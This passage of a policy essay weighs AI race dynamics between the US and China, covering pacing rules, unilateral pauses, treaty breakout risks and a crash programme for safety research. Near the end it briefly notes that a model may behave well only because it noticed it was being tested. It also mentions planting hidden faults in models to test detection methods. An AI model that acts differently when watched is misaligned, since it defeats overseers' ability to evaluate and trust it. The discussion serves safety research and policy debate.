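of that lead, or three to six days. Selling China advanced chips would cost far more. Alexander cites a projection in which sales cut the American advantage to about twofold. Starting from tenfold, that is a loss of 8 to 17 months on the same scale.

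The weak point of his estimate is that it converts everything into money. A law that made developers wait a month for an inspector could delay them by a month, however little the inspector charged. His 1 per cent includes some delay, but he based it on conversations, not measurements. He was also writing about disclosure and testing, not pacing. On his scale, the 126 days that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would reduce a tenfold advantage to between 4.5 and 6.7 times. So the estimate is a good answer to people who say ordinary safety rules would lose the race, but it doesn't show that a serious slowdown would only slightly reduce the advantage.

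### Stop, alone or by treaty

Lifland supports much of Amodei's law but disagrees about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. He expects many years, not one or two. No American lead is that long, so he thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

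This has the advantage of testing whether China will agree before assuming that it won't, but it could be dangerous if the treaty broke down. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, describes this risk in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's treaty plan. A country that still had its data centres and very capable AI could break out of the treaty so fast that a delay of days in stopping it might be fatal. It could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips and send troops to guard the data centres. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres so that rivals could destroy the centres quickly. Few governments would accept that, and the arrangement would be even harder with three or more countries.

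Other critics don't want to wait for a treaty. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the car would slow only to 85. He calculates that if Anthropic trains six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them, a 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. This is more than twice the delay in either of the forecasts, so his scorn doesn't depend on a low estimate of the delay. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever competitors do.

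Alexander calls this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and opposes it. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes his reply to Buterin. Alexander would most like a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He compares that to Ukraine laying down its arms because war is evil, or a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with the analogy of a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the competition. Pace's analogy fits better if the main danger is loss of control, because a nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy without being fired, whereas a superintelligence might destroy its owner simply by running.

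RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, puts numbers on the case for Anthropic continuing to compete. Suppose things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds powerful AI first and 60 per cent if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, things go well 67 per cent of the time when it competes and 60 per cent when it stops. But suppose stopping might also persuade everyone to pause, and things would go well 95 per cent of the time after a general pause. Stopping permanently is then better if the chance that it leads to a general pause is above about 19 per cent.

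*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that need not be permanent. A company would halt its work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. If a failed pause cut Anthropic's chance of finishing first from one in three to one in four, things would still go well 65 per cent of the time, and the pause would be worth trying even if it had only a 6 per cent chance of success. However, the company would have to decide whether its rivals had really followed, and Irving says that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

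These sums also leave out how competing affects everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can still set an example from second place. In the sum above, Anthropic's participation is worth only 7 percentage points, so it does harm on balance if it makes the whole race more than 7 points riskier. Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that people who are helping to make something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

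### Drop the race frame

Some critics would rather stop talking about a race because the talk benefits those who use it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned much less than the people beside them, they would soon apply for jobs there. Bank supervisors work inside banks, but only because the government requires it. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this by asking for a law requiring evaluators, though the law would still have to specify who pays them.

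Alexander finds that people on the other side also invoke the race when it suits them. Some of those who say that safety rules would make the US lose the race with China, such as David Sacks, have also worked to loosen controls on chip exports. By Alexander's figures, those controls matter a hundred times as much to the race as the safety rules do. Even Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line.

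The usual reply is that the warnings about AI are not a marketing trick. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that fear of AI is sincere and widely shared, but it has no bearing on whether China is racing or America must hurry.

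If Beijing did start a sprint, though, refusing to call it a race wouldn't remove the danger. It is more useful to judge each policy first as if no rival existed, and then ask what the rival changes. Better security for model weights is worth having with or without a rival. Skipping a safety test is worth considering only because of the rival, so anyone who proposes it should have to show that the rival is close and that the time saved would matter.

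### Aim the urgency at safety

A government could also call for wartime urgency against the dangers of AI. Samuel Hammond argued for this in FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), saying that policymakers had no time for their usual drawn-out procedures. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* imagines a crash programme that begins when leading scientists accept the danger, only months or a few years before some company builds AGI. Such a programme would depend heavily on earlier research, as the Covid-19 vaccine effort did.

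Past sprints worked when people knew the route, money could relieve the bottleneck, success was easy to recognise, and there were people and equipment to spare. Safety work meets these conditions unevenly:

| | Known route | Could money relieve the bottleneck? | Clear test | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Mostly | Yes | Fairly clear: hire people to steal them | Some |
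| Containing and monitoring today's agents | Partly | Mostly | Partly | A lot, inside the companies |
| Aligning superintelligence | No | Partly | No | A lot, inside the companies |

The first two rows are reasonable targets for a sprint. Aligning superintelligence looks more like curing cancer did in 1971. Researchers disagree about the method, and a model that behaves well in a test may have noticed that it is being tested. A team can partly address this by planting a hidden fault in a model and seeing whether other teams can find it. This measures whether the methods work on today's models, but doesn't show whether they would work on much cleverer ones. For now, the government would do better to fund many competing approaches than to promise a solution by a set date. A partial success could add to the danger if it led developers to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation.

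A safety programme would have much more slack to draw on than a sprint to AGI, because it could take researchers and chips from work on AGI. Every transfer would slow capabilities as well as speed up safety, which partly removes the need to choose between funding alignment and slowing AI down. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated that choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and ended much closer to agreement than they began.

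Suppose a developer raises the share of its researchers and chips working on safety from 20 to 50 per cent. The share working on capabilities falls from 80 to 50 per cent, so by Tadepalli's formula capabilities work slows to 0.625 times its former speed, and a year's progress takes 19 months. Safety work gets 2.5 times the resources for 1.6 times as long. By the time the developer's models reach the level they would have reached in a year, it has done four times as much safety work as it would have done under the old split.

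A developer that did this alone would fall about seven months behind a rival that started level and continued at full speed. Even if a law made every American developer do it, the country could still lose up to seven months to China, which is about the whole lead Epoch AI measured in January.
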